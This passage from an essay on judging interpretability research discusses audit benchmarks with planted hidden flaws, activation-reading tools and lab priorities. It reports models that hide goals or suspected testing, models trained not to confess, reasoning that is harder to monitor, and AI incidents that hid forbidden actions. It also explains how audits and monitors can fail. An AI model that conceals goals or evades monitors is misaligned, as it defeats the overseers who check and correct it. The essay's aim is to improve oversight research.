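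Nothing in this training directly rewards faithful or readable descriptions. Two networks passing information to each other could in principle develop a private code, like the full stops and commas in the film review example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. The audit result is stronger evidence than good reconstruction, because an agent can't find a flaw using descriptions it can't interpret. The researchers also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. These cases had no known correct answers, so the researchers checked them with other methods.

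### Audits as a headline metric

The share of planted flaws that a method finds would make an attractive headline metric. The right answers are known, anyone can understand the result, and finding planted flaws is close to something that safety researchers want to do. But the metric would be noisier than it looks. If a method finds half of 14 planted flaws, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Testing on 56 models would reduce this to about 7 points if all their flaws were unrelated, but many of the models in *AuditBench* share a flaw.

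The greater danger is that methods could become good at finding only planted flaws. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject, using only the first few words of unrelated texts. The difference revealed what the training was about. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data, these traces largely disappeared. A method that relies on such traces could top a leaderboard based on planted flaws but miss a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training.

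*AuditBench* provides more evidence that the way flaws are planted affects how hard a model is to audit. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, and training a model more thoroughly not to confess made the audit harder. The ranking of two auditing methods could therefore reverse if the organisers planted the flaws differently. This resembles the Systran problem, in which BLEU favoured systems trained on the same kind of text as the references.

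Researchers may soon optimise for such tasks directly. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the non-profit laboratory Transluce to train a model that answers questions about other models, such as whether one has a goal it would not admit to. The oversight model would train first on a large collection of experiments on the other model, then on many oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally on answering questions in ordinary language. Planted flaws are a convenient way to create tasks with known answers. But if most of the tasks used them, training would reward the oversight model for spotting signs of planting as much as for understanding the model it examines. Steinhardt wants answers that people can "justifiably trust", which would require testing the oversight model on kinds of flaw that were absent from its training.

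Organisers could limit the problem by changing their planting methods every year and keeping the new ones secret, as WMT did with its test texts. They should also include some models with no planted flaw, because only these would show how often an agent raises a false alarm. An agent that reports a hidden political loyalty in every model will sometimes be right, just as "A man is playing" fits many videos. Naturally occurring flaws that developers later understood would make the best test, but there are few of them, and agents may have read about them.

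### Practical goals at the laboratories

Two of the leading interpretability teams have changed their goals in response to such findings. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, choose those where its skills gave it an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. In his talk, Nanda says researchers can follow their curiosity for a limited time, but should then use an objective task to check that what they found is true and useful.

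Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

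Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment of their quality is more useful than any benchmark score in this field, because it concerns how far people can depend on them for a particular job.

The practical approach still relies on proxies. Nobody can test a method on a dangerous future model, so the DeepMind team uses tasks on current models that should resemble the real problem. Barez and colleagues classify this approach as "proxy-task-oriented" and list how faithfully such proxies represent the real problem among the field's open questions. A proxy task such as finding a planted flaw is much closer to the goal than lowering reconstruction error, but researchers can still overfit to it.

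### The case for understanding without an immediate use

Some researchers think usefulness is too narrow a test for a science. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same month as the DeepMind announcement. Gao points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful. Barez and colleagues also treat complete mechanistic understanding as a research programme in its own right, alongside the pragmatic one.

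There are good reasons to judge an explanation's truth separately from its usefulness. A true explanation can do worse than a simpler method on a practical task. Language models are trained extensively to follow instructions, so prompting would probably steer them better than even a perfect map of their concepts. AxBench therefore shows that SAEs are a poor tool for steering, but it doesn't settle whether their features are real. A method can also be useful without explaining anything. For example, a linear probe may detect harmful requests almost perfectly without showing whether or how the model uses that information.

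A short deadline also steers researchers towards problems that someone has already noticed. Lee and colleagues want interpretability not only to repair known faults but also to reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason, and to predict failures before anyone has seen them. They argue that this requires claims about a model to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many current explanations fail these standards, whether or not they are useful. One of their examples is a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Researchers found it with an autoencoder trained on chats, but the result did not carry over to ordinary web text.

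The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous models are a year or two away, a tool that catches some misbehaviour now is more useful than a theory that might be complete in ten years. But an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the auditor was likely to find any flaw that existed, and testing auditors on planted flaws is a doubtful way to estimate that likelihood. Ruling out a hidden goal, rather than failing to find one, would require knowing a good deal about how the model works.

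Predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may be a fairer test of this kind of research than immediate usefulness. The "living room" feature would have failed that test as soon as someone tried it in French, whether or not a living-room detector was useful.
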